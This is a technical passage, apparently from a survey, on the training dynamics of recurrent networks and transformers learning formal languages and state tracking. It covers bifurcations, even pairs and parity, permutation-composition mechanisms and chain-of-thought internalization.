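The theorems concern the size of the gradient, but its direction determines what the network learns. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, analysed that direction. They collect the hidden vectors from all starting points and time steps into one large array $h$ and consider $D_\theta h$, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights $\theta$. Each gradient step is

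$$\delta\theta = -(D_\theta h)^T \nabla_h L,$$

leaving out the step size, so every error has to pass through this matrix to affect the weights.

Near a simple bifurcation, a standard result reduces the network's behaviour to one number. The hidden vector is approximately $\bar{h} + \alpha v$, where $\bar{h}$ is the fixed point, $v$ is the direction in which it is about to lose stability, and $\alpha$ is the position along that direction. For a pitchfork,

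$$\alpha_{t+1} = (1 + \mu)\alpha_t - \alpha_t^3,$$

and the bifurcation happens when $\mu$, which depends on the weights, passes zero. The one-unit network has this form near $w = 1$, with $\mu = w - 1$ and a rescaled $h$.

Close to the bifurcation, $\alpha$ becomes extremely sensitive to $\mu$. In the one-unit network, a small starting value $h_0$ becomes about $w^t h_0$ after $t$ steps, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $t w^{t-1} h_0$. After 100 steps, this derivative is about $0.003 h_0$ at $w = 0.9$ but $100 h_0$ at $w = 1$. Errors along $v$ barely decay near the bifurcation, so the effects of a weight change accumulate.

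If this sensitivity is much larger than all the others, $D_\theta h$ is close to a matrix of rank one. Almost any weight change then moves the hidden vectors in the same pattern, $\phi$, and only the size and sign of the movement differ. Suppose the total loss is a sum of sub-task losses $L_m$, and let $a_m$ measure how steeply $L_m$ rises along $\phi$. With $a$ for the sum of the $a_m$ and $c$ for a positive constant,

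$$\frac{dL_m}{ds} \approx -c\,a_m a,$$

where $s$ is training time. Take two sub-tasks with $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = -1$, so that $a = 2$. The first loss falls at a rate of $6c$ and the second rises at $2c$. The total still falls, so gradient descent continues in that direction. Hazelden and Shea-Brown call this "tunnel vision".

They first checked the approximation in 32-unit tanh networks. They built one of five kinds of bifurcation into each network and differentiated with respect to all 1,056 weights and biases. For the four kinds that involve a single direction, the effective rank fell to 1.00–1.07 at the sampled point closest to the bifurcation. The predicted matrix differed from the true one by 0.7% to 8.4%. The fifth kind creates an orbit, which needs two directions, and its effective rank was about 2.08.

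They then trained a network to settle at one of two fixed points if the starting vector was in one of two outer groups, and into a repeating orbit if it was in a central group. The network trained on both sub-tasks throughout. Near step 8,800, when the first fixed-point bifurcations occurred, the fixed-point loss dropped abruptly and the orbit loss rose. The orbit loss stayed high for much longer, but not because the network lacked capacity, since it eventually learned both sub-tasks.

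The formula correctly predicted the signs of most of the main changes in the two losses. It also had some large misses, which Hazelden and Shea-Brown attribute to moments when more than one direction mattered. The predictions use measurements of the network at each event, so they show which sub-task gains from a bifurcation but do not forecast when the bifurcation will happen.

An intervention gave further support. Rescaling the gradient along the three most sensitive directions removed the large swings in the loss, while rescaling it along only one did not. Hazelden and Shea-Brown did not establish that these were the directions of the bifurcations.

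### Loss drops without a bifurcation

In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) found that a network's loss and the geometry of its hidden space can change separately. Their main task was delayed addition, in which a network sees a stream of random numbers, two of them marked, and must output the sum of those two at the end. During training, the loss typically plateaus and then drops suddenly.

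In one 40-unit network, the *slow points*, where the hidden vector moves very little, rearranged around epoch 800 and formed a second arm. The loss spiked briefly, then returned to its plateau. The lasting drop came only around epoch 2,500, when the slow points formed a plane-like structure. The weights changed permanently during the earlier rearrangement, which appears to have been a step towards the solution, but the loss curve showed little sign of this change.

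A network can also improve suddenly without a bifurcation. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained 100 networks whose recurrent weights allow an exact count of fixed points, and 97 learned the task. About a fifth of these had a single fixed point throughout the sudden improvement. These networks had formed a flat region in which a stored number drifts too slowly to matter before the trial ends. Across all the networks, accuracy rose with the extent of this region but showed no clear relation to the number of fixed points.

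Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, give a simple model of how a network can hold a value without a fixed point. One number $\kappa$ changes over continuous time at the rate

$$\dot{\kappa} = r + \kappa^2.$$

When $r$ is negative there are two fixed points. They meet and vanish at $r = 0$, but for small positive $r$ the number lingers near zero. Starting from zero, it escapes after a time of $\pi/(2\sqrt{r})$, which is about 16 for $r = 0.01$ and 157 for $r = 0.0001$. A task with a fixed deadline only requires the escape to come after the deadline. The two-unit network of Tino and colleagues got its short training strings right in a similar way, by moving slowly past an unstable point.

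Slow movement also seems to help cause the improvement. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained 20 networks with strong initial recurrent weights to judge which of two channels had more pulses, and none left the plateau in 30,000 epochs. When they penalized step-to-step changes in half the units, 14 of 20 left it. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) instead gives networks more reachable stable states before ordinary training begins, and reports large gains.

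### Splitting and merging in the same run

A bifurcation like the one in the one-unit network increases the number of places where a hidden vector can settle, while a merger reduces the number of distinct vectors among the histories an analyst samples. In the joint task, a training loss fell at the bifurcation, but in van Rossem and Saxe's parity experiments, mergers began when the training loss was already near zero, and the sudden improvement was on longer strings.

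String length could help to distinguish a bifurcation from mergers that close a finite automaton. Just below $w = 1$, the one-unit network retains its bit for a limited time, which grows as $w$ approaches 1. If training approached such a bifurcation slowly, accuracy would improve on strings of 25 symbols before it improved on strings of 1,000. Mergers that close the automaton should reduce errors at all lengths together, as van Rossem and Saxe observed. But if the weights crossed the critical value within one epoch, measurements made once an epoch would also show errors falling at all lengths together.

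The parity run probably contained both processes. The untrained network mapped a 1 followed by many 0s to almost the same vector as a string of only 0s. A network that solves parity at every length must keep the vectors for these two inputs apart, however many 0s follow. So during training, the number of long-run destinations under repeated 0s must have risen from one to at least two. Van Rossem and Saxe did not track fixed points, so this increase could have happened while the tree of states was growing or while it was collapsing.

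A bifurcation can also start a gradual merger. Suppose two equivalent histories in the one-unit parity machine have hidden numbers 0.01 apart near the same stable point. At $w = 1.01$, just past the bifurcation, they are still about 0.008 apart after ten more identical symbols. At $w = 1.5$, the gap after ten symbols is less than 0.000001. As $w$ grows, an analyst with a fixed cutoff would therefore count more and more equivalent histories as merged, although the two states they merge into appeared suddenly at the bifurcation. The merger condition of van Rossem and Saxe does not cover this effect.

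Most of the recent evidence on bifurcations comes from tasks quite different from automaton learning. The brain-cell network reproduces a time series, and delayed addition requires storing a continuous number, which a flat region can do better than a few separate points. The joint task of Hazelden and Shea-Brown is closer. Its two fixed points and one orbit loosely resemble the behavior of an automaton with two loops and a cycle when a single symbol is repeated. But the network receives no symbols, so it doesn't have to learn transitions between stored states. A network learning an automaton must use the same weights to update its state for every symbol, so a bifurcation that creates a state under one symbol might temporarily disrupt the transitions under another.

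## A one-layer transformer learning even pairs and parity

A transformer does not carry a single hidden vector from symbol to symbol, so one pass through it has no fixed points to track. If the model is small enough, though, we can work out mathematically how its weights change during training. Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, analyse how gradient descent trains a one-layer transformer on two regular languages, with every weight starting at zero.

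### Even pairs

A string of *a*s and *b*s belongs to the language *even pairs* if the adjacent pairs ab and ba occur in it an even number of times in total. For example, aabba is a member because it contains one ab and one ba, for a total of two.

Each ab or ba in a string is a change of symbol. A string with an even number of changes ends on the symbol it began with, and one with an odd number ends on the other symbol. A string is therefore in the even pairs language exactly when its first and last symbols match.

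An automaton that reads from left to right needs five states for even pairs: a start state and one for each combination of first and latest symbol. A transformer can look at both ends of the string at once, so it only has to compare the first and last symbols. It can't take this shortcut for parity, which depends on every symbol. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested networks on strings longer than any they had trained on. The best transformers scored 96.4% on even pairs but 52.0% on parity, barely better than guessing. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, found that transformers which had fitted parity in training scored about 55% to 85% on a test with long strings, while recurrent networks reached 100%.

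### The model

Each symbol enters the model as a vector that depends on both the symbol and its position, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. An *a* in position 1 therefore has nothing in common with a *b* in position 1 or an *a* in position 2. For a string with vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_L$, the output is

$$T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \varphi_\ell \,(u \cdot x_\ell), \qquad \varphi_\ell = \frac{\exp(x_\ell^\top W x_L/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(x_k^\top W x_L/\lambda)}.$$

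A positive $T$ means "member" and a negative $T$ means "not a member". Training adjusts the vector $u$, which is the linear layer, and the matrix $W$, which controls attention. The constant $\lambda$ is fixed in advance and damps the attention.

The *token score* $u \cdot x_\ell$ measures how strongly a symbol in a given position pushes the answer towards "member". The *attention score* $x_\ell^\top W x_L$ determines how much weight that symbol gets and also depends on the last symbol. The output is the average of the token scores, weighted by attention.

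The training set contains every string of up to $L_{\max}$ symbols. With $y = 1$ for members and $y = -1$ for non-members, each string contributes a logistic loss of $\log(1 + e^{-yT})$, scaled so that every length counts equally.

### Learning to compare two symbols

At the start, attention is uniform and the output is zero for every string. Among strings of any given length above 1 with a given symbol in a given position, exactly half are members, so their effects on $u$ cancel. The strings *a* and *b* are exceptions because each starts and ends with the same symbol, so both are members and there are no non-members of length 1 to cancel their effects. The first step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, raises the token scores in position 1 to $\eta/4$ and changes nothing else.

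These two one-symbol strings therefore start the whole process. Without them the gradient at zero would be exactly zero, and training would never begin.

After that step, every string of length $L$ has an output of $\eta/(4L)$, which is slightly too high for the non-members. Their errors are now slightly larger than the members', so they have more influence on the next step and push the token scores of later positions below zero. The scores at position 2 fall furthest because every string of two or more symbols includes that position.

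Attention also begins to change. More attention to position 1 raises the output, which lowers the loss on members and increases it on non-members. Since *a* and *b* have separate vectors, $W$ can treat the two cases differently. Gradient descent raises the attention score of the first symbol when it matches the last symbol and lowers it when they differ, so the model comes to compare the two ends of a string.

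The changes reinforce one another. As the token score at position 1 rises, selective attention to that position reduces the loss more. As attention in non-members shifts away from position 1, their outputs depend more on the later positions, whose scores fall further. Huang, Liang and Yang prove that in this phase the token scores at position 1 grow in proportion to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps, while those at later positions fall in proportion to $\eta^2t^2$.

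This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the finished comparison. The token scores are 1 in position 1, −1 in position 2 and 0 elsewhere. The attention score, after division by $\lambda$, is 1 for a first symbol that matches the last, −1 for one that doesn't, and 0 for all other positions. On aabba, positions 1 and 2 get weights of about 0.40 and 0.15, and the output is 0.26. On aabbb, they get about 0.08 and 0.23, and the output is −0.14.

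By the end of the first phase, the attention layer's outputs are *separable*, meaning that some $u$ would classify every training string correctly. One such $u$ has the same pattern as in the example, positive in position 1 and negative in position 2. The model's actual $u$ may not yet classify every training string correctly.

### Widening the margin

In the second phase, attention changes little and training mostly adjusts the linear layer. Many choices of $u$ can separate the two classes. The *maximum-margin* choice $u^*$ is the shortest vector for which $yT \geq 1$ on every string, with attention fixed as it was at the end of the first phase.

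Logistic loss favours this direction because it never quite reaches zero. Once every string is on the correct side, making $u$ longer still lowers the loss, and the strings closest to the boundary contribute most to the gradient. The growth is slow, as a single string with margin $m = yT$ shows. For large $m$, both its loss and its gradient are close to $e^{-m}$, so roughly

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = e^{-m}, \qquad m = \log(1+t), \qquad \text{loss} \approx \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

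The better the model does, the weaker the signal to improve. Huang, Liang and Yang prove that the length of $u$ grows at least logarithmically. Their abstract says that the loss falls as $1/t$, but the theorem in the paper is weaker:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = O\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}\|u^*\|^2}{\eta\sqrt{t}}\right),$$

and it holds only up to a final step of order $\lambda^{2/3}/(\eta L_{\max})$. The theorem also guarantees only that $u$ comes within a small angle of the maximum-margin direction, though that is close enough to classify every training string correctly.

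### Conditions and experiments

The theorem requires a small step size $\eta$, a $\lambda$ of at least order $L_{\max}^2$, and a first phase of at most order $1/(\eta L_{\max})$ steps. It also requires the learning rate for $W$ to change from $\eta\lambda$ to $\eta$ after the first phase, while the learning rate for $u$ stays at $\eta$.

Dividing the attention scores by $\lambda$ also divides the gradient for $W$ by $\lambda$. The larger step cancels this at first, and the switch to a smaller step then slows the training of attention by a factor of $\lambda$, so the contrast between the phases partly results from the schedule. Huang, Liang and Yang defend the schedule as an approximation to Adam, a common training method that adjusts each step to the size of recent gradients.

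Under these conditions, the first phase also changes attention very little. The bounds in the proof limit the size of $W$ at the end of that phase to about $1/L_{\max}$, and the model then divides the scores by $\lambda$. With $L_{\max} = 6$ and $\lambda = 36$, and ignoring constants, the divided scores would change by about 0.005, which moves an attention weight of 1/6 by less than 0.001. This small change makes the classes separable, but $u^*$ must then have a very large norm to give a margin of 1.

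This seems to undermine part of the guarantee. The paper argues that a large enough $\lambda$ makes the final loss as small as desired, but this treats $\|u^*\|$ as fixed. A larger $\lambda$ makes the tilt smaller, so $\|u^*\|$ has to grow at least in proportion to $\lambda$, and the bound gets worse because it contains $\|u^*\|^2$. The proof also allows $W$ to change by a constant amount in the second phase, which is more than it grew in the first. The analysis is therefore more convincing about how the comparison starts to form than about how training ends.

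The experiments used all 126 strings of up to six symbols, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2$. They made the switch at step 100, whereas $1/(\eta L_{\max})$ is under two steps, so attention had much more time to develop. The loss fell quickly towards zero. The token score rose in position 1 and fell in positions 2 and 3, and position 1 received more attention in members than in non-members. The length of $u$ began to grow logarithmically at about step 600.

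The same pattern appeared with $\lambda$ at 10 and 18, and also with a constant learning rate, so it doesn't depend on the switch. Huang, Liang and Yang also report two phases in a four-layer language model trained on Shakespeare. None of this tests generalisation to new strings, since the training set for even pairs contained every string of up to six symbols. A seventh symbol would have a position vector that training never used.

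### Parity as repeated comparison

The same model cannot compute parity in one pass for strings of three or more symbols. Once the last symbol is fixed, the sign of the output is the sign of a sum in which each position contributes a number that depends only on its own symbol. Suppose the task is to say whether the number of *b*s is even. Then aaa and bba need positive sums, while aba and baa need negative ones. But the first pair of sums has the same total as the second, because both pairs contain one *a* and one *b* in each of the first two positions. The total cannot be both positive and negative. (The transformer layer that Liu and colleagues describe escapes this limit because it has a nonlinear stage after attention.)

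A chain of thought avoids the problem. If *a* stands for an even count of *b*s so far and *b* for an odd one, the parity machine's next state is *a* when its current state matches the next symbol and *b* when they differ. For example, an odd count followed by another *b* becomes even. Each transition therefore requires comparing two symbols, which a model trained on even pairs can already do.

Huang, Liang and Yang therefore run the even-pairs model in a loop, with no further training. At each step, the model compares the first and last symbols of the string. The procedure appends *a* if they match or *b* if they differ, then deletes the first symbol. The steps for babb, which has three *b*s, are:

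| Step | Current string | First and last symbols | Symbol appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | babb | b, b | a |
| 2 | abba | a, a | a |
| 3 | bbaa | b, a | b |

The final *b* correctly means "odd". The loop takes the original symbols in the order 4, 1, 2, 3, but parity does not depend on order.

### Training with the chain of thought

The second method trains the model to write the chain itself and keeps the original string in place. For babb, the text grows to babba, then babbaa, then babbaab. The model must compare the last symbol with the symbol at position 1, then 2, then 3, so learning to compare only the two ends of a string is no longer enough.

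Training uses *teacher forcing*, in which the model receives correct earlier steps instead of its own outputs. Each step therefore becomes a separate classification task. For four-symbol inputs, the training set contains all strings of the lengths that arise in the chain, each labeled by whether its last symbol matches the one in the relevant position.

Training on these strings alone failed because the gradient vanished. With no one-symbol strings, the effects of members and non-members cancel exactly at the start of training. Huang, Liang and Yang added the even-pairs task on shorter strings, which supplies the missing gradient, and proved that the same two phases follow.

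The attention pattern is different, however. After the first step of the chain, the symbol to compare is in a position with a negative token score. According to the proof in the paper's appendix, that symbol gains attention when it differs from the last symbol and loses attention when it matches, the reverse of what happens with position 1 in even pairs.

Kim and Suzuki (2024) had already proved, in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, that a one-layer transformer can learn the parity of a hidden subset of its input bits in a single gradient update, training only the attention layer and using teacher forcing on the intermediate steps. Gradient methods without intermediate supervision need a great many updates. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly derives a much better learning bound for parity over all the input bits when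 the model writes out its steps.

### Where the state is

Huang, Liang and Yang follow the actual weights from the first update, whereas van Rossem and Saxe's theory lets hidden vectors move freely. They also identify which examples start the process and explain why attention becomes selective. But the model learns only to make a comparison. In the loop, the current state of the parity machine is the last symbol in the text, and the model computes only the transition. The experimenters chose the two states and their names when they decided what each appended symbol would mean.

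The written symbol already represents equivalent long histories in the same way, so the model never has to learn that they are equivalent. Its training has no counterpart to the growing tree and later mergers in van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks. The model is more like the 60-state transformer, which also wrote its state into the text, although analysis of that transformer found neurons associated with particular states.

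In the version trained with a chain of thought, the vectors depend on position, so $W$ stores a separate comparison for each step instead of one general transition rule like an automaton's. Huang, Wen and colleagues study a one-layer transformer with no information about position, which can reuse one rule at every step. They prove that it generalizes to inputs well beyond its training length on some state-tracking tasks, but it still writes down every state.

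If training removes the written states gradually, the network has to do the computation internally. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that this kind of training can lead a network to form partial results internally. In their experiment, a four-layer transformer learned the parity of 16 hidden bits out of 30. As the written steps disappeared, the layers came to hold the parities of pairs of bits, then of groups of four, eight and sixteen. However, the researchers had fixed in advance the attention mask and the connections between layers to match this arrangement. The partial results also form a tree, so they differ from the running states of a machine that reads one symbol at a time.

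Networks with more freedom do not seem to keep the sequence of states. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add numbers modulo $n$ over 15 to 25 steps. Training on final answers alone failed. Training with all the intermediate states and then removing them one by one often produced a four-layer network that answered correctly without writing any of them, and sometimes a single layer was enough. Among networks with roughly the same number of weights, wider ones succeeded more often than deeper ones, which does not fit well with the idea that each layer takes over one written step. Accuracy on inputs from a different distribution fell as more states were removed.

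Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity in this way. At first, the model writes the running parity after each relevant bit. As training removes these steps, the weights for its first answer come to include one more relevant bit at each stage. The finished model computes a weighted sum of all the relevant bits, then applies a fixed function that gives 0 for even totals and 1 for odd ones. It is correct on every input and doesn't represent any of the intermediate parities.

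## Transformers learning to compose permutations

The analysis by Huang, Liang and Yang was possible because their model had one layer and tracked only two states. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained multi-layer language models to track the arrangement of a set of objects as a sequence of moves reorders them. Each model learned one of two mechanisms, and some models that differed only in the order of their training data learned different ones.

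### Rearranging three objects and five

If three objects start in the arrangement ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. The same swaps in the opposite order give CAB, so the order of the moves affects the result, whereas order doesn't matter in addition modulo 60. There are six arrangements and six possible moves, counting the one that leaves everything in place. The minimal automaton therefore has six states, and the version with five objects has 120.

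The five-object version matters more widely because of a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s. He showed that any computation done by a tree of simple logic gates whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length can be reduced to composing permutations of five objects. Simulating a finite automaton is one such computation. Each input symbol defines a function from states to next states, and a tree can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one function covers the whole string.

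Barrington showed how to translate any such computation into a longer list of permutations of five objects. The translation represents a 0 by leaving the objects alone and a 1 by a fixed cycle of all five. To compute "p and q", the list applies p's cycle, then q's, then undoes p's, then undoes q's. If either input is 0, its two steps do nothing and the other input's two steps cancel. If both are 1 and the cycles are suitably chosen, the result is another five-object cycle, which can serve as the input to the next gate. With three objects, this fails at the second level, because the first level can produce only rotations, and the four steps always cancel when applied to two rotations.

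A machine that composes permutations of five objects can simulate any finite automaton if the input is first translated into a sequence of those permutations. A network trained directly on another automaton might still use a different mechanism, and Li and colleagues leave that question open.

They generated a million sequences of 100 moves for each version of the task and kept 90% for training. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a public 12-layer language model already trained on text, and trained it for 20 more epochs. After every move, the model had to output the current arrangement. It did not read these outputs back, so it had to work out each arrangement from the moves alone, whereas the 60-state transformer with a chain of thought could use its own text as memory.

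### Combining neighbouring blocks

The first mechanism relies on the fact that permutations are associative: $(a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$ gives the same result as applying the four moves one by one. Write $h_{t,l}$ for what position $t$ holds after layer $l$, starting with its own move, $h_{t,0} = a_t$. Each layer then combines two neighbouring blocks:

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}.$$

After one layer, a position holds the combined effect of the last two moves, after two layers the last four, and after $l$ layers the last $2^l$. If the sequence up to that position contains fewer than $2^l$ moves, the position holds the combined effect of all of them.

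Starting from ABC, "swap the first two" gives BAC, "swap the last two" then gives BCA, "bring the last to the front" gives ABC, and a second "swap the first two" gives BAC. The associative mechanism composes these four moves in two layers.

| Position | Its own move | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | swap first two | move 1: swap first two | unchanged |
| 2 | swap last two | moves 1–2: send first to the end | unchanged |
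| 3 | last to the front | moves 2–3: swap first two | moves 1–3: no change |
| 4 | swap first two | moves 3–4: swap last two | moves 1–4: swap first two |

At position 4, the second layer combines "send first to the end" with "swap last two". Applied in that order, they take ABC to BCA and then to BAC, the right answer. The layer reaches this answer without using the arrangement after three moves.

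An automaton computes the arrangement after each move in turn. A transformer that used one layer per move would need about 100 layers for 100 moves, and Pythia-160M has 12, so it is unsurprising that Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation. If each layer instead doubles the number of moves combined, seven layers are enough, since $2^7 = 128$. Liu and colleagues had already used a construction of this kind to prove that shallow transformers can simulate automata, but the proof does not show that training finds suitable weights.

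### Computing parity first

A permutation is even if it takes an even number of swaps and odd if it takes an odd number. The final arrangement is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd moves, and even otherwise, whatever order the moves come in. In the example, moves 1, 2 and 4 are odd, so the final arrangement must be one of the three odd ones, BAC, ACB or CBA. A transformer can count the odd moves in a few layers, however long the sequence is.

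The second mechanism, which Li and colleagues call *parity-associative*, does this first, then finds the remaining information by combining blocks as before. They knew of no earlier proposal to solve the task this way, and they leave the second stage vague because different runs seemed to represent that information differently.

The remainder is hard to handle separately because combining the remainders of two blocks also requires the parity of one of the blocks. For example, "swap the first two" followed by "bring the last to the front" turns ABC into CBA, while the reverse order gives ACB. Both results are odd, so they differ only in the remainder. This difference arises because moving a rotation past a swap reverses the rotation's direction.

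### Identifying the mechanism

To tell the mechanisms apart, Li and colleagues worked out what each would look like under activation patching and under a linear probe. For patching, they took pairs of sequences that differ only in the first move. They ran the model on the altered sequence, but after some layer $l$ they restored the original activations at every position up to $t$. Their score measures how far this brings back the original answer:

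$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}},$$

where LD is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered one. A score of 1 means full recovery.

In the associative mechanism, the stretch of positions that an analyst has to restore doubles with each layer. With eight moves, restoring position 1 is enough before the first layer. After one layer, the stretch must reach position 2, because the last position will get its information about the first move from there. It must reach position 4 after two layers and position 8 after three. The share of positions at which a probe can read the current arrangement should also double with each layer.

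The parity-associative mechanism should differ in two ways. A probe should decode the parity of every arrangement after a small fixed number of layers, even when it can't yet decode the arrangement itself. Patching should also give only partial scores in a middle region, because restoring the activations there recovers part of the remainder but not the parity.

Trained models fell into these two groups, for both three and five objects, and the probe results always matched the patching results. In parity-associative models, patching located the parity calculation at roughly layers 3 to 5. Some early attention heads in these models attended almost entirely to odd moves. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd moves than to even ones. The top two heads in a three-object model of this type scored 90% and 86%, while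 no head in an associative model scored above about 3%.

With three objects, the late activations of parity-associative models formed a triangular prism. An arrangement's parity determined its triangular face, and the remainder determined its corner on that face. The pairs of arrangements at matching corners of the two faces varied from run to run.

Li and colleagues call these signatures "necessary, but not sufficient" for the mechanisms. Any method that handles longer histories in deeper layers would raise a state probe's accuracy with depth, and the doubling pattern rules out fewer alternatives than an exact account of the weights would. The attention maps of associative models also looked like several overlapping trees with redundant branches, which is messier than the table above. There is good evidence that information moves in roughly doubling steps and that only some models extract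 parity early, but weaker evidence about how a layer multiplies two permutations.

Neither mechanism works for arbitrarily long sequences. Accuracy was perfect up to about the training length and then dropped steeply. In associative models, parity and arrangement failed at the same length, while in parity-associative models parity stayed accurate for longer. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports results on the five-object task suggesting that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. The doubling scheme would share its blocks between lengths, so the two findings are hard to reconcile unless the training set-up determines how much a model shares between lengths.

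### How the mechanisms separate during training

Both types of model learned short sequences before long ones. In the associative models, accuracy on parity and on the full arrangement rose together. The parity-associative models first got the parity right along the whole 100-move sequence, and only then learned the arrangement. The associative models tended to converge faster and reach a lower loss.

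Gradient descent might find parity first because parity is the easiest partial answer to compute. It is the only information about the final arrangement that doesn't depend on the order of the moves. Knowing it halves the number of candidate arrangements, which can lower the loss at each position by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A model could also track only where object A is, but that position depends on the order of the moves, and tracking it takes a three-state automaton in the three-object task.

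In the first phase, the model's outputs match those of a correct but coarser automaton with two states, *even* and *odd*. The second phase divides these into six states for permutations of three items, or 120 for permutations of five. This resembles the splitting that Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland saw in their small recurrent network. However, Li and colleagues measured errors during training and applied their probes and patching to finished models, so they don't show whether the hidden representations split at the same time as the outputs.

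Li and colleagues could classify a model's mechanism from its errors after 10,000 steps, about 7% of the full training run at their batch size of 128. In another experiment, they trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 moves of each sequence, then 25, 50 and 100. They expected this to discourage the parity method, which seemed less useful on short sequences, but three of the five models still learned it. All five were perfect after training on 25 moves, but only the associative models could extend what they had learned to 50 moves.

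To find out what determines which mechanism a model learns, Li and colleagues varied the architecture, size, initial weights and order of the training data, using up to 12 data orders. Size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models usually learned the associative mechanism if they were pretrained on text and the parity-associative mechanism if they started from random weights. In some cases, changing only the order of the training examples changed the mechanism, so the task, the loss and the set of examples do not determine which mechanism forms.

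### Changing the mechanism through earlier training

Training on text is only correlated with the associative mechanism, since text has many features that might matter. Li and colleagues therefore designed their own preliminary training for models with random weights.

In the first intervention, the models learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents whose symbols were the six permutations of three objects. The documents were generated by a *topic model* with four topics. Each topic favours certain symbols, and each document mixes the topics in its own proportions. The documents contain no information about how permutations compose. Models that were then trained on the composition task always became associative. A second set of topics had the same effect.

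In the second intervention, the models first learned to output only the parity of the sequence, and then became parity-associative. This also worked on Pythia models pretrained on text, which would otherwise have tended towards the associative mechanism. A third method added a loss term that was lower when parity was easier to read from an early layer, and this also consistently produced parity-associative models.

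As a control, Li and colleagues trained models to predict the next symbol in sequences of random permutations. The proportion of each mechanism did not change, so earlier exposure to the symbols and extra steps of next-symbol prediction are not enough to explain the effect of the topic documents. The control does not test whether any learnable task would favour the associative mechanism, because random sequences leave a model with almost nothing to learn. Parity training suggests that this is not the case, since it is learnable but makes models less likely to use that mechanism.

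The researchers changed the earlier task, held the later one fixed, and found that a different mechanism formed, which supports the claim that the earlier task causally affects which mechanism the model learns. The result also shows that gradient descent on one task can reach different mechanisms depending on the starting weights, and that a feature learned earlier can become part of a later solution.

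In the parity experiment, however, Li and colleagues classified the runs by their errors after 10,000 steps, not by patching the finished models. A model that can already compute parity at the start will naturally be better at parity than at arrangements early on, whatever it learns later, so these errors may not reflect how the finished model works. Patching the final checkpoints of the same runs would remove this doubt. The topic-model experiment does not have this problem, but nobody has shown which property of the documents leads the models away from parity.

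The effect of training on text also seems to depend on how the task is presented. Li and colleagues wrote the three-object moves as English instructions, such as "swap positions 2 and 3", and compared one Pythia model pretrained on text with one that was not. The pretrained model had the parity-associative signature and the other looked more purely associative, which is the reverse of the usual pattern with symbols. This could be chance, since they examined only one model of each kind, but it makes it risky to predict how language models track ordinary situations from the symbolic task. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that larger language models gather the relevant information at the last token once the question is clear, rather than building up states step by step across tokens or layers.

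### Taking away the intermediate states

Every sequence in the permutation experiments included the correct answer after each of its 100 moves. The answers after one or two moves are easy to learn, and the models learned short histories before long ones. Tsilivis and colleagues, whose transformers learned to drop their written steps, tested what happens without the intermediate answers.

The experiments compared three kinds of training data for the same automata. Suppose the task is to add 3, 4, 2 and 3 modulo 5, so that the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 2. One model's training answers contain only the final 2. Another's contain all four totals as a chain of thought. A third model starts with all four, and the totals are then removed one at a time from the left, so its training answers go from "3 2 4 2" to "2 4 2", "4 2" and finally "2". On counters like this one, each model trained for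 50,000 steps, with 128 new random sequences at each step. With sequences of 25 numbers, each stage of removal lasted 2,000 steps. On permutations of three objects, training lasted 200,000 steps in total.

Runs ended with either good or roughly chance accuracy, so Tsilivis and colleagues used 30 seeds in each main comparison and counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 95%. Training with every state written out succeeded. As with counters, training on permutations of three objects failed when only the final states were given, but often worked when the intermediate states were removed in stages. The networks that failed had the same architecture as those that succeeded, so they could represent a solution, but training on final states alone did not lead them to it.

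The order in which the states are removed also matters. On counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, removing them from the left worked about a third of the time, while removing them from the right never worked. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this is because of where the model has to jump over the removed states. With removal from the left, the jump always comes directly after the input. With removal from the right, the example goes from "3 2 4 2" to "3 2 2" to "3 2", so the jump moves at each stage and the model would have to relearn it in a new position.

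But gradual removal was not essential. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained models on a random mixture of all the stages from the start, with an extra symbol that gave the length of the required answer. These models could also learn to answer directly. They kept the ability to write out the full chain, which made them more accurate on unfamiliar input distributions. Most of the benefit seems to come from the examples with intermediate states, and a network can apparently learn the short and long forms at the same time.

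Training succeeded less often on counters modulo 11 and 13 than on counters modulo 14, 15 and 16, although the first two have fewer states. Tsilivis and colleagues connect this with a theorem about how compactly a transformer can represent a counter. A network can count modulo 15 by counting modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately and combining the results, so the width it needs grows with $3 + 5 = 8$ rather than with 15, but a counter with a prime modulus, such as 11 or 13, can't be split this way.

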